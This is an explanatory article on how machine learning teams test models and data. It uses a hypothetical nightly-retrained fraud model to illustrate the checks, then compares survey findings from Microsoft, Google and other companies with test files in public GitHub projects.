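# Which machine learning tests teams actually use: evidence from surveys, interviews and code

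## What the checks are and how their use is studied

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from example data instead of a programmer writing them. This process is called training, and its result is called a model. Banks use models to spot stolen cards, and websites use them to decide what to show people. Models can fail in ways that ordinary software does not, so engineers have developed tests for them, and software-engineering researchers have tried to find out which ones teams use.

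*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines testing as anything people do to reveal a mismatch between how a machine learning system behaves and how it should behave. The fault may be in the data, the team's training code or the software library that code relies on. A data check is an automatic test of the data entering a model. A model check is a test of the trained model's behaviour. Monitoring means checks that keep running on a model's inputs and outputs after release.

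### One model, retrained every night

In a hypothetical example, a team at a payments company runs a model to detect card fraud. Each payment is a row in a table, with columns for the amount, currency, country, type of shop and age of the customer's account. The model gives each row a score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks the payments with the highest scores. Each night, a scheduled job trains a new model on the past month's payments and replaces the old one. The team labels a payment as fraud when a customer or an investigator reports it, and treats it as genuine until then. Those labels are the ground truth, the correct answers the team can use to evaluate the model, but they arrive late and some never arrive.

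The nightly job begins with a schema check, which compares the day's rows with a written description of the table. This description, the schema, lists the columns, whether each holds numbers or text, and which values a text column may take. If a new version of the phone app sends "Portugal" where the schema allows only "PT", the check fails, the job stops before training, and an engineer has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. TensorFlow (2018), Google's open-source machine learning project, tells users of its validation library to repair the data or, if the change is legitimate, update the schema. Many data sources come without a schema, as Amazon's *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* notes, so somebody has to produce one. Google's system drafts one from the data, according to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, and engineers then review it and keep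 it under version control like source code.

A range check compares values with set limits, such as no amount above 50,000 euros, no negative account age, and at most 1% of country fields empty. Some kinds of model cannot handle missing values, so pipelines commonly fill them with a default, which can hide the gaps from a range check that runs later. If the fraud pipeline writes 0 into an empty account-age field before the check runs, the check passes and the model scores long-standing customers as new.

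Limits also leave a good deal of room for error. If a bug makes the app send cents in place of euros, a 45-euro dinner becomes 4,500, well inside the limit. This is a job for a drift check. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a paper on data checks at Meta, write out a simple version. It takes one daily statistic $Q$ of a column, such as the mean, and accepts today's value if it lies within

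$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} Q(t-i) \;\pm\; z\,\sigma$$

The first term is the average over the last seven days, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those seven values (a measure of their spread), and $z$ sets how many standard deviations the team will tolerate. For example, if the daily mean payments over the week were 41, 42, 40, 43, 47, 52 and 50 euros, their average is 45 and $\sigma$ is about 4.3. With $z = 3$, the check accepts a mean from 32 to 58 euros and rejects one of 4,500.

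A mean of 61 on Black Friday also triggers a warning, although people are only shopping. A warning when nothing needs fixing is a false alarm, and a check's alert precision is the share of its warnings that point to a real fault. The check can also miss a real problem. If thieves switch to small purchases at petrol stations, there may be too few of these purchases to move any column's average, even though the relation between a payment's details and fraud has changed since the model was trained.

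An engineer runs a smoke test during the day, after changing the training code. It checks that the code runs and gives a plausible result, without checking the details. The fraud team's version trains on 500 rows, scores ten payments and confirms that it gets ten numbers between 0 and 1. If it crashes, the change stays out of the nightly job. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist of 28 tests from Google, recommends an even smaller test that generates random data and runs a single step of training. This exposes many common mistakes in calling a library, without the hours that a full training run can take.

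Once the new model is trained, the job tests it on held-out data, payments that were kept out of training, by comparing its scores with the labels. Plain accuracy would be useless here because, if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time. The team instead measures the share of frauds caught when the company blocks a fixed number of payments. Breck and colleagues want an automated system to either "bless the model or veto it" at this point. They suggest a loose limit to catch slow decline over many versions and a tighter one for comparison with the previous version. If the system vetoes the new model, yesterday's model stays in service.

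But the held-out rows come from the same table as the training rows, so they have the same faults. If the team had no data checks and the country column had been blank for most of the month, the new model would learn to predict without it, score well on held-out rows with the same blanks, and pass. Shankar and colleagues give this as the reason for checking data as well as models. They add that when someone repairs the column, the live data no longer resemble the training data, and the model's performance can suffer again.

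An overall catch rate can hide a bad failure for one group of customers. Suppose the held-out set contains 1,000 frauds, 20 of them on Portuguese cards. The old model caught 700 frauds, including 14 of the Portuguese ones. The new model catches 715, but only 4 of the Portuguese ones. The overall catch rate has risen from 70% to 71.5%, while the rate for Portuguese cards has dropped from 70% to 20%. A subgroup check repeats the held-out comparison for each country, and the model is rejected if the catch rate for any country falls too far. When a group is small, a strict limit will sometimes lead to a rejection by chance alone, because each of 20 frauds changes the catch rate by five percentage points.

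A metamorphic test needs no labels. The team takes real payments, changes them in a way that should have a predictable effect on the score, and compares the scores before and after. Converting an amount from euros to the same sum in dollars should barely change the score. Cutting the age of an account from nine years to one day should not lower the score. When a pair of scores breaks one of these rules, an engineer looks at the payments and judges whether the model is at fault or the rule was too simple.

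Monitoring starts when the new model goes live. Using limits the team set at launch, it checks the day's inputs, the share of payments blocked and, as labels arrive, the share of frauds caught. An alert comes too late to stop the release, so it goes to the engineer on call, who can switch back to the previous model. Some faults only show at this stage. For example, the fraud team computes account age with one program for nightly training and a faster one for live payments, and the two can disagree. Breck and colleagues recommend logging a sample of live rows and comparing the two values for each payment, which should be identical.

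### What "we use it" can mean

The team may never have written the subgroup check. An analyst may run it by hand in a notebook, perhaps once a quarter or after a complaint. It may run every night and post a chart to a channel that nobody reads. Or it may be part of the release process, so that a bad result for Portugal blocks the new model.

An engineer in any of the last three situations can truthfully say "we use it", but the protection differs. The notebook catches a fault up to three months late, the unread chart catches nothing, and only the check in the release path works when everyone is busy with something else. Teams can move from one situation to another without deciding to. When people develop alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after too many false or trivial ones, a working check becomes as ineffective as the unread chart, even though the code hasn't changed.

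*The ML Test Score* gives a team half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. It gives no separate points for acting on a failure, although one of its 28 tests is whether a check can block a new model.

A check that can block a new model may do so too often, which leaves an old model in service while the thieves change their methods, or too seldom, which lets broken models through. Shankar and colleagues treat this trade-off as the central difficulty of data checks at Meta. It may therefore be sensible for a team to run a noisy check without letting it block models.

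### Why a model is harder to test than ordinary code

A tester can check a hand-written rule that payments above 5,000 euros need a second look by trying 4,999 and 5,001. A fraud model has no written threshold to test this way, because its behaviour comes from the training data. Breck and colleagues compare training to compilation, the step that turns source code into a running program, with data as part of the source. A change in the data can therefore alter the product as much as a change in the code. The parts are also hard to test one at a time because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, low accuracy is typically the joint effect of the data, the training code and the machine learning library.

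Chance also affects the results. Training usually starts from random numbers, and even when engineers fix those, parallel computation can process the rows in a different order each time. Suppose the fraud team trains five times on identical data and gets catch rates between 70.8% and 71.9%. A fall from 71.5% to 71.0% the next night is then no evidence of a fault. Under these conditions, the familiar test that stores a known good output and requires an exact match fails constantly, and Breck and colleagues advise against it. Allowing a tolerance prevents these failures, but any margin wide enough to allow for chance also lets small faults through.

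The third difficulty is the lack of a test oracle, which is any means of telling whether an output is right. A pocket calculator can check a function that adds sales tax, but nobody knows the right answer for a payment that arrived a minute ago, which is why the company needs a model. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces this problem to a 1982 paper by Elaine Weyuker on "non-testable" systems and argues that built-in randomness makes it worse.

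The fraud team is better off than many because customer reports eventually supply labels. But customers don't dispute payments that the model blocks, since those never go through, so the team may never learn whether they were genuine. Buying labels can be expensive, according to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), and substitutes such as metamorphic tests only partly make up for missing labels.

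### How researchers find out what teams do

Researchers have four kinds of evidence: questionnaires, interviews, test code and the records of deployed checks.

Questionnaires are the easiest way to reach many companies, including those that keep their code private, but the results depend heavily on who answers. For *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues recruited paid participants in August 2025 through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. They screened out 170 people who lacked the relevant knowledge or experience, then discarded 31 of the 131 completed questionnaires, most of them for failing an attention check (a planted question that tells the reader which answer to tick). The screening avoided many guessed answers, but it also meant that the remaining 100 people already knew what machine learning testing is, and they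 probably test more than the average team does. Surveys that rely on volunteers probably have a similar bias, since people who care about testing have more reason to reply.

Survey results depend just as much on wording. Cannavale and colleagues defined testing broadly, including model evaluation and data validation, so someone who only computes held-out accuracy counts as a tester. Their answer scale, which runs from "Not familiar" through "Never" to "Always", measures frequency, so an engineer whose nightly chart goes unread could truthfully answer "Always".

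Attention checks catch careless answers but not sincere errors, which are the more serious problem with self-report (what respondents say they do, as distinct from what code or logs show). The best-known measurement of such error comes from ordinary software development. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) recorded the activity of 2,443 software engineers in the editors where they write code. According to a 2021 summary of the paper in It Will Never Work in Theory, a digest of software research, developers spent a quarter of their time on tests but believed they spent half. That factor of two may not hold for machine learning teams, but it is a reason to read reported use as an upper estimate.

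Interviews bring out reasons and sequences of events that a questionnaire's designer did not think to list. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) asked 18 engineers from different companies open-ended questions. An interviewer can ask for details, such as who last opened a particular chart. However, 18 people are too few to give a reliable percentage, and all of them had been responsible for a model in production, so the sample leaves out teams whose models never got that far. The answers are also still self-reported, and people remember dramatic outages more readily than uneventful weeks.

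Breck and colleagues went through their checklist in structured interviews with 36 teams at Google. This made the answers comparable and left room for follow-up questions, but the teams were describing their habits to colleagues who were promoting the checklist.

Researchers can study test code without relying on anyone's memory. They collect public projects, pick out the test files and classify them. Cannavale and colleagues did this alongside their questionnaire, using 398 projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and 100 recorded changes. The fraud team would not be among them, because a payments company keeps its code private. Test files also don't include checks that run in a dashboard or a commercial monitoring service. A test file shows that somebody wrote a test, but not whether the test still runs or whether anyone acts on its results.

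Sorting the files also introduces errors. Cannavale and colleagues had a language model choose the files and give each one a single dominant label, so a file with both a smoke test and an accuracy check counts only once. In a trial against human judgement, about 30% of the files the model chose were not machine learning tests. Two of the researchers labelled 35 files themselves and agreed with the model's choice of strategy for 17. They regard its choices for the other 18 as defensible alternative readings. That may be fair, but this much disagreement makes small differences between categories unsafe to interpret.

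Records from deployed checks come closest to showing whether a check affects what teams do. They can show when an alert fired, whether an engineer responded and whether the model then got worse. Companies seldom publish such records, and those that do tend to be large firms writing about their own tools. The published accounts can also leave out how teams respond to the checks. Google's *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that hundreds of product teams use its system, but not how many of them let it stop a release or how many ignore it.

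Precision figures from such records depend on what counts as a real fault. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues call a day's data corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse, for instance 5% below its average of the past week. By that standard, a warning about a broken column that the model barely uses is a false alarm, even if the engineer who receives it finds it useful and fixes the column.

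## Questionnaire surveys at Microsoft, Google and across companies

Companies seldom publish records of their checks, so most of what researchers know about everyday use comes from asking people. The largest surveys, from Microsoft, describe well how people check their work but contain almost no figures for how many run a given check. A review of Google teams and a 2020 survey of people at many companies come closer to providing such figures.

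### Checks that people name without prompting

In *Data Scientists in Software Teams*, Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) surveyed Microsoft employees who analyse data. They invited 2,397 people, and 793 replied. About a quarter of the invitations went to staff with data science jobs and the rest to subscribers of internal mailing lists on data science or machine learning. Many respondents were software engineers or program managers who did some analysis alongside their main work, and only 51% said they built predictive models. Much of the survey is therefore about data analysis in general rather than machine learning specifically.

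Kim and colleagues asked respondents how they make sure their input data are correct and how they come to trust their results. Both questions were open-ended, and the researchers later sorted the answers into themes.

Some data scientists describe ordinary data checks in their answers. They look at the format and type of each field, and some write scripts to verify that a table's columns are well defined. They also plot the data, compute histograms, look at individual rows, and compare data sources and investigate discrepancies.

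A less obvious check tests how groups within the data relate to each other. One respondent gave the example of 20% of customers downloading a product from a particular channel, while 80% of the activated licence keys come from that channel. Either the data are faulty or customers are doing something that nobody understands. For the fraud team, an equivalent might be a country with 2% of the payments and 30% of the fraud reports. Each figure would pass a range check because it is plausible on its own.

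People check results by comparing them with past figures or human-assigned labels, repeating the analysis, and asking colleagues to review the code and reasoning. Some also use what Kim and colleagues call dogfood simulation, in which a data scientist uses the product, notes what they did, and then looks for those actions in the output of the analysis. The tester knows the right answer because they created the events. The fraud team could make ten purchases and confirm that ten rows arrive with the right amounts and countries. That would test the data pipeline, but it would reveal little about whether the model can detect fraud.

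Much of this work is manual. One respondent wrote that there was "no empirical formula" and that colleagues reviewed the input as a group to look for discrepancies. Kim and colleagues conclude that validation needs more structured processes and better tools.

They give percentages only where one group of respondents differs from the rest. They used 532 answers about working hours to sort people into nine clusters by how they spend their time. Among the "Data Shapers", 16% mentioned comparing results with human labels, against 4% of everyone else. Simulation came up in 10% of answers from "Data Preparers" and 3% of the others.

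Counts of unprompted answers, such as the 4%, are better read as a lower bound on use than as an adoption rate, because respondents write what comes to mind. An engineer who compares results with labels every day may write only "code review", perhaps because the labels seem too obvious to mention. Tick-box answers are more likely to overstate use.

The differences between clusters are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. If they had compared nine clusters on ten themes each, about four or five differences would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

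One of the larger differences concerned the "Data Evangelists", who promote data science and run teams that do it. The paper groups them with managers. They were more likely to name validation as a problem (21% against 8%) and to say that no perfect method exists (24% against 11%). Perhaps they worry more because they have to defend the results to others.

### Maturity, experience and what they leave out

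A year later, another Microsoft team, which shared three authors with the first, studied machine learning itself. For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 people, most of them in senior roles, and used the interviews to design a questionnaire. They sent it to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning, and 551 replied. The paper reports a response rate of 13.6%, but 551 out of 4,195 is 13.1%. Both Microsoft surveys recruited through such mailing lists, so some people may have answered both.

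Amershi and colleagues divide the work into nine stages, which run from deciding what a model should do, through data collection, cleaning and training, to evaluation, deployment and monitoring. For a given stage, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with six statements about their team:

- it has defined goals for the stage;
- it does the work in a consistent manner;
- it has largely documented its practices;
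- it does the work mostly in an automated way;
- it measures how effective it is;
- it continuously improves its practices.

The average of the six ratings $S_1$ to $S_6$ is the maturity index for that stage:

$$\text{maturity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} S_i$$

Suppose an engineer on the fraud team rates model evaluation 5 for goals, 4 for consistency, 2 for documentation, 5 for automation, 3 for measurement and 3 for improvement. The six ratings add up to 22, so the index, which is their average, is about 3.7.

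Respondents also rated how effective their team's practices were at that stage, again from 1 to 5. Amershi and colleagues compared these ratings with the index using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everyone in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 across stages, which they take as a sign that the index is valid.

The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because the same person gave both ratings in the same sitting, and an engineer who is proud of the team will probably score it high on both. Nobody compared the ratings with anything outside the questionnaire, such as the number of faulty models that reached customers. The correlation shows that people who call their team's work consistent and well documented also tend to call it effective, but not whether teams with a high index catch more faults.

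The index also does not show which checks a team runs. The questionnaire, Microsoft Research's *Software Engineering and AI*, describes model evaluation as computing statistics on a model's performance on offline benchmark data. A team that computes one accuracy figure a month and a team that runs subgroup checks for 40 countries every night could both strongly agree that they evaluate models consistently. The questionnaire also asked respondents to describe their practices in a few sentences and list their tools, but Amershi and colleagues used the free-text answers to identify challenges and best practices and did not count how many teams run each check.

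Each respondent rated only the two stages that took up most of their time. An engineer who spent 20 hours a week on training, ten on data cleaning and one on evaluation would not have rated evaluation. The ratings for evaluation therefore come from people for whom it is a large part of the job, and teams that neglect it are mostly absent, which probably makes evaluation practice look better than it is.

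The paper doesn't even show the general level of teams' self-ratings. Its chart of overall effectiveness compares nine application areas, but for confidentiality it replaces their names with letters and omits the numbers from the axis. Readers can see that teams in some areas rate themselves higher than teams in others, but not whether a typical team gives itself a 2 or a 4.

Survey respondents described their challenges in their own words, and Amershi and colleagues split 308 of the respondents into three groups by years of personal experience with AI. "Model evolution, evaluation, and deployment", which covers revising a model, judging the new version and releasing it, was the 15th-ranked challenge in the least experienced group, sixth in the middle group and fourth in the most experienced. The most experienced group mentioned it nearly four times as often as the least experienced. Problems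 with finding, cleaning and managing data ranked first in all three groups.

Amershi and colleagues suggest that experienced people get the harder tasks. Newcomers may also not have released enough models yet to see one fail. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations or show that anyone's worries changed over time. The category also combines evaluation with deployment, so the rise may reflect the difficulty of releasing models more than that of testing them.

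Amershi and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, on personal experience, team experience, formal education and other factors. They found five significant relationships, none of which involved model evaluation. The climb from 15th to fourth in what people wrote therefore needs a second survey to confirm it.

When describing good practice, teams told Amershi and colleagues that they use score cards with several metrics and test sets carefully assembled to represent what the model should do. They also keep a person involved. For example, one respondent described looking at individual errors to work out why a category was doing badly.

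*Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) found the same mixture, with teams judging test results mainly by metrics and supplementing these with methods based on their own experience. The researchers, some of them from Microsoft, collected 87 survey responses and interviewed seven senior practitioners from well-known IT companies.

Li and colleagues also studied how teams collect test data and run tests. They found that teams collect test data differently for the model, the data and the code, and that each has its own difficulties. The fraud team, for example, could test its currency conversion code with a few invented rows, but would need thousands of real, labelled payments to test the model.

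Running the tests brought two major problems. The first was entanglement among the components of a system. Suppose the fraud model uses a risk score for each shop that comes from another team's model. If that team retrains its model, the fraud model's catch rate can fall even though the fraud team has changed nothing. A test of either model alone may miss the fault. The second problem was regression, where a new version of a model performs worse than the one it replaces.

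### Test by test at Google

Breck and colleagues asked about specific tests, which avoided the vagueness of maturity ratings. Their 28 tests cover data, models, infrastructure and monitoring, with seven tests for each. They interviewed 36 Google teams for the 2017 paper. No test was used by more than 80% of those teams, but most tests earned at least some credit at half the teams or more.

These figures are high compared with the other surveys, but they come from a company that Breck and colleagues describe as valuing rigorous testing. Teams also got credit for tests they ran by hand, and it is unclear whether the 80% includes teams that ran a test only that way.

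Many teams used canarying, which means releasing a new model to a small share of live traffic first and increasing the share if the model behaves well. Far fewer had an integration test, which runs the whole pipeline from raw data to a working model. Those tests often covered serving predictions but not training, because training was often a loose collection of scripts and manual steps.

According to Breck and colleagues, comparing input values in training with those in live use is perhaps the most important of their tests and the least implemented. They say that mismatches between the two had caused production problems at a wide range of teams. This check would catch the fraud team's two programs computing account age differently.

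Convenience seems to matter more than need in determining which checks teams adopt. Teams that used canarying usually did so because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had tried it once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again. Breck and colleagues admit that comparing training and live values is difficult, and argue for building the comparison into a shared platform so that work done once benefits many teams.

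Their candidate was TFX, Google's platform for machine learning pipelines. They scored an imaginary system that used TFX and followed its standard recommendations, and it rated as "reasonably tested". This is a sensible estimate of what good defaults could do, but they had not yet measured real teams using TFX.

Canarying is easy to use, but it may not give teams the best protection. It catches many faults, but Breck and colleagues point out that it usually does so long after the engineering decision that caused them. If the fraud team misreads a column when it designs a new input, a simple test could reveal the mistake that afternoon, while canarying may reveal it weeks later, when the model is already handling a small share of real customer traffic.

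The interviews also revealed gaps that the teams had not noticed. One team discovered that the thousand-line file that created all the inputs to its model was untested. Another realised during the interview that it could not tell whether its global service was making poor predictions in a single country.

A third team, which worked with speech, said confidently that its system could not be biased, because it dealt only with sound waves. The interviewers asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and whether the team had sought diversity among the people it hired to rate the system's output. The team agreed that it had not considered this. On a questionnaire, the same team could have sincerely answered "yes" to a question about fairness.

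Checks can also be missed when teams rely on each other to make them. Several teams assumed that the people running the much larger service that supplied their data would notice any problems. Others assumed that engineers working on the system that used their predictions would notice faults there. A member of such a team could honestly report that somebody checks the data, even though the supplier may have no reason to check the one column the smaller team's model depends on.

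Teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them, since a photograph, for example, has no country column with a list of allowed values. A low adoption rate can therefore include teams that have no use for a test as well as teams that neglect it. Breck and colleagues thought that image and audio teams should still inspect their raw data by hand.

A team's overall score is even harder to interpret than the figures for single tests. Breck and colleagues add up the points in each of the four groups and take the lowest total, because they regard all four groups as essential. If the fraud team earned 5 for data, 4 for infrastructure, 3.5 for models and 1.5 for monitoring, its score would be 1.5, which their scale describes as a first pass at getting a system ready for production. This rule gives a team a reason to work on its weakest area, but a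 team that scores 1.5 may be running a dozen tests or more.

### Adoption across companies

For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020) surveyed members of machine learning teams across employers. They collected 29 recommended practices from research papers, blogs and company publications, then asked respondents how far their team followed each one. They recruited through personal contacts, Twitter, blogging sites and local meetups, and received 313 usable replies.

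Respondents could answer "not at all", "partially", "mostly" or "completely". For sanity checks on all external data sources, 9.62% answered "completely", 34.04% answered at least "mostly", and 65.92% answered at least "partially". The share of respondents whose teams check their external data therefore depends on which answers are counted.

Serban and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking. Among the 29 practices, external data checks came 22nd on the share of "completely" answers, 23rd once they added "mostly" and 19th once they added "partially". The average of these positions is

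$$\frac{22 + 23 + 19}{3} \approx 21.3$$

which put the practice in 22nd place overall. For the other practices the paper prints only this final rank, along with average percentages for broad types. Practices designed specifically for machine learning averaged 16.9% for "completely", 50.0% with "mostly" added and 83.9% with "partially" added. External data checks belong to this type, and they fall well below its average at every level.

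The most widely adopted practice was choosing a training objective that the team can measure and understand. Sharing that objective within the team ranked second, and keeping versions of data, models and training scripts ranked third. Assigning an owner to each feature (a model input, such as account age) ranked last, and removing unused features ranked second to last.

People reported measuring the model far more than testing the data and code that go into it, a pattern that Google's untested thousand-line file also fits. Continuous measurement of a model's quality during training ranked fourth, though a team can measure quality without letting a poor result stop a release. Monitoring of deployed models ranked 12th. Checks that the input data are complete and well distributed ranked 18th, external data checks 22nd and tests of the code that prepares features 23rd. Automated regression tests,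 which repeat old tests after each change to confirm that nothing has stopped working, ranked 27th.

A likely reason is that people who train models routinely need a measure of quality to tell whether the latest version is an improvement. A data check is useful only when something breaks, and somebody has to write it beforehand. At Microsoft, Amershi and colleagues noted that the structure of a dataset can change several times a day, so keeping a schema up to date takes considerable work.

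Serban and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that the least adopted practices tend to need more effort and knowledge. This fits shadow deployment, which ranked 25th and needs advanced infrastructure. In a shadow deployment, a new model receives live inputs alongside the old one, but the company doesn't act on the new model's outputs. Like the canarying at Google, it suggests that teams adopt a cautious form of release when their tools already support it. The explanation fits regression tests less well, because they are standard in ordinary software, though Serban and colleagues observe that testing is a known difficulty there too.

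Respondents also tended to report certain practices together. Those who reported monitoring deployed models tended to report logging predictions together with the model version and input data (Spearman correlation 0.51), and those who reported testing their feature code tended to report removing unused features (0.56). Good infrastructure could explain these correlations, since a team that has built one tool can more easily add another. They could also arise because some people answer "completely" more readily than others.

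The percentages also depend on who replied. Reported adoption was higher in North America than elsewhere, in technology companies than in other organisations, and in large teams than in small ones. Europeans were overrepresented, and people who follow machine learning blogs and go to meetups have probably heard of more of these practices than most.

Serban and colleagues also tried to find out whether the practices help. They asked respondents to rate the quality of their team's software and used a regression to predict the ratings from six practices, including regression tests and peer review of training scripts. The predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in the ratings, and a similar model accounted for 71% among respondents held out of the calculation. But respondents were rating their own team's software, so the result has the same weakness as the maturity index at Microsoft.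 Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that perceived effects match real ones.

Earlier surveys asked about difficulty instead of adoption. According to Serban and colleagues, two surveys published in 2019, by Ishikawa and Yoshioka and by Wan and colleagues, drew most of their respondents from Asia. Both concluded that machine learning is particularly hard to test because there is no test oracle, results vary from run to run, and test coverage is hard to define.

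In ordinary software, coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests run. A test that sends one payment through the fraud model may run every line of the scoring code without showing how the model treats other payments. This may be part of the reason regression tests rank so low, since a team that cannot tell how much its tests cover has trouble deciding when it has enough of them.

### Which figures can be compared

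| Year | Survey | Sample | What people were asked | Main figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Breck and colleagues | 36 Google teams | Whether the team runs each of 28 tests, by hand or automatically | No test at more than 80% of teams; most earned some credit at half the teams or more |
| 2018 | Kim and colleagues | 793 Microsoft employees | In free text, how they ensure that data and results are right | No overall rates; 16% of one cluster and 4% of the rest mention human labels |
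| 2019 | Amershi and colleagues | 551 Microsoft employees, plus 14 interviews | Six maturity statements on two stages of work; challenges in free text | No adoption rates; evaluation and deployment rank 15th to fourth among challenges |
| 2020 | Serban and colleagues | 313 people at many organisations | How far the team follows each of 29 practices | External data checks: 10% completely, 34% at least mostly, 66% at least partially |
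| 2022 | Li and colleagues | 87 survey responses, plus 7 interviews | How teams collect test data, run tests and judge results | Metrics first, supplemented by experience |

Google may well test more than other companies, but this can't be concluded from comparing its 80% with the 66% for external data checks. The 80% is an upper limit for the most popular of 28 tests, while the 66% is for a single practice that ranks low on its own survey's list. Breck and colleagues also counted teams, whereas Serban and colleagues counted individuals, several of whom could belong to the same team.

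The same check can also count differently in each survey. Suppose an engineer on the fraud team runs a schema check by hand on two of the team's five outside data sources and writes up the results. Serban and colleagues would probably record "partially". Breck and colleagues might give half a point. In the survey by Amershi and colleagues, the check could affect a rating only if data collection or cleaning was one of the engineer's two main activities, and it might then lower the automation score. Kim and colleagues would learn about the check only if the engineer mentioned it in a written answer.

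Ranks are easy to misread. In the survey by Serban and colleagues, measuring model quality ranked fourth among the practices that teams follow, while the most experienced staff at Microsoft ranked evaluation and deployment fourth among their challenges. These results are compatible, because people complain most about the work they actually do. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between items, so two neighbouring practices might differ by half a percentage point or by ten.

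The surveys also don't show a trend. In 2017, comparing training and live values was among the rarest tests at Google, and in 2020, checking for "skews between models" ranked 17th of 29 practices across companies. This difference doesn't establish progress, because the wording and the companies differ, and the later list includes practices that hardly anyone follows, such as feature ownership, which raises the rank of everything else. Showing a trend would require asking similar groups the same question twice, and none of these research teams repeated another's questions about checks.

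Comparisons within a single survey are safer because the same people answered on the same scale. Two such findings seem fairly solid: Google teams used canarying more than integration tests or comparisons of training and live data, and respondents across companies reported measuring models more than checking data or testing code. Neither depends on exact percentages, but both could reflect what people like to say about their work.

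All five surveys also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they contain little about teams that build a product on another company's language model, where nobody on the team has seen the training data and the supplier may change the model. Newer questionnaires focus more directly on particular activities. The 2025 survey by Cannavale and colleagues covers testing techniques, and *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) combines 16 closed questions, meant to measure how common monitoring practices are, with nine open ones.

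## Reported use compared with test code in public repositories

None of those surveys compared people's answers with the tests they had written. Cannavale and colleagues came closer in 2025, when they classified 2,018 test files from open-source projects and asked 100 practitioners how often they use the same techniques. Reported use differed sharply from what the files contained. For example, 59 of the practitioners said that at least about once a month they run adversarial tests, which feed a model inputs crafted to fool it, but only one of the files was mainly an adversarial test.

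Some people probably exaggerate their testing, but part of the gap between reported use and test code comes from how the researchers found and counted the tests. That part is much larger for some techniques than for others.

### What the test files contain

Cannavale and colleagues started from a published collection of machine learning projects on GitHub and kept 398 that train their own models and are reasonably popular and active. A script gave each Python file up to nine points for signs of being a machine learning test, such as a name containing "test", an import of a library like PyTorch, or words like "accuracy". They passed the 5,429 files with at least four points to a language model, which classified 2,018 as machine learning tests. A more powerful language model then labelled each of those 2,018 files with its main testing technique.

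Smoke tests were the most common, with 933 files (46.2%). Rule-based checks, which compare a result with a fixed rule or a stored reference, made up 369 files (18.3%). Black-box tests, which check only a model's inputs and outputs, made up 210, and 174 files used cases that require knowledge of the application, such as a rare traffic situation for a self-driving car. Metamorphic tests accounted for 67 files (3.3%) and fuzz tests, which feed in random inputs to provoke a crash, for four.

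DeepChem, an open-source library for drug discovery, has a typical smoke test. It trains a classification model for 20 passes over a small dataset, then requires an ROC-AUC of at least 0.9 on the same data. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model should do well because it has just seen the answers. According to a comment in the code, the test is meant to show that the model can overfit, or memorise, a small dataset. If a change to the training code stops the model from learning, the score stays near 0.5 and the test fails. A model that is useless on new data could still pass. The label is also debatable, because requiring a score of 0.9 is stricter than checking that the result is plausible, and another reader might call this a model check.

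The metamorphic example comes from GluonNLP, a library of language models. The test swaps the rows and columns of the input, runs a version of the model built for that layout, swaps the output back and checks that it matches the original result. This is a metamorphic test, but it checks how the code handles data layouts rather than what the model has learned. A test that converted the fraud team's payments from euros to dollars would check the model's learned behaviour.

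Most projects seem to write their tests with NumPy, a general library for numerical work, as the developers of GluonNLP did. NumPy accounts for 28.9% of imports in the test files and PyTest, a general testing tool, for 10.3%. Cannavale and colleagues found no imports of Deepchecks or Giskard, two tools made for testing machine learning. They found 244 imports of LangSmith, another specialised tool, all from one large project, MLflow.

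The 46.2% figure may overstate the lead of smoke tests. The trial against human judgement found an error rate of about 30%, which would mean that roughly 620 of the 2,018 files were not machine learning tests. The second model set aside only 81 files as unclassifiable or not tests. In the worst case, where it labelled all the remaining mistakes as smoke tests, their true share would be about 28%, barely ahead of rule-based checks. The real share is probably well above that.

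Smoke tests may also be common because nearly half the projects with test files are general data science tools or machine learning frameworks. Their developers need to know that every model type runs, but they have no live customers and no fraud losses to measure.

### What practitioners reported

The survey listed the same techniques, with a short description of each. The least frequent option that counted as use was "Rarely", meaning about once a month. The table counts everyone who chose "Rarely" or a more frequent option.

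| Technique | Files where it is the main technique | Respondents who use it at least about monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Input testing (examining the quality of data) | 1 | 89% |
| Smoke testing | 933 | 84% |
| Black-box testing | 210 | 84% |
| Rule-based checking | 369 | 81% |
| Metamorphic testing | 67 | 75% |
| Data linting (automatic rules for datasets) | 2 | 72% |
| Adversarial testing | 1 | 59% |
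| Fuzz testing | 4 | 57% |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 45% |
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 39% |

The 75% for metamorphic testing includes 23% who do it about once a month and 36% about once a week. Only 16% do it more often, so routine use is much lower than 75%.

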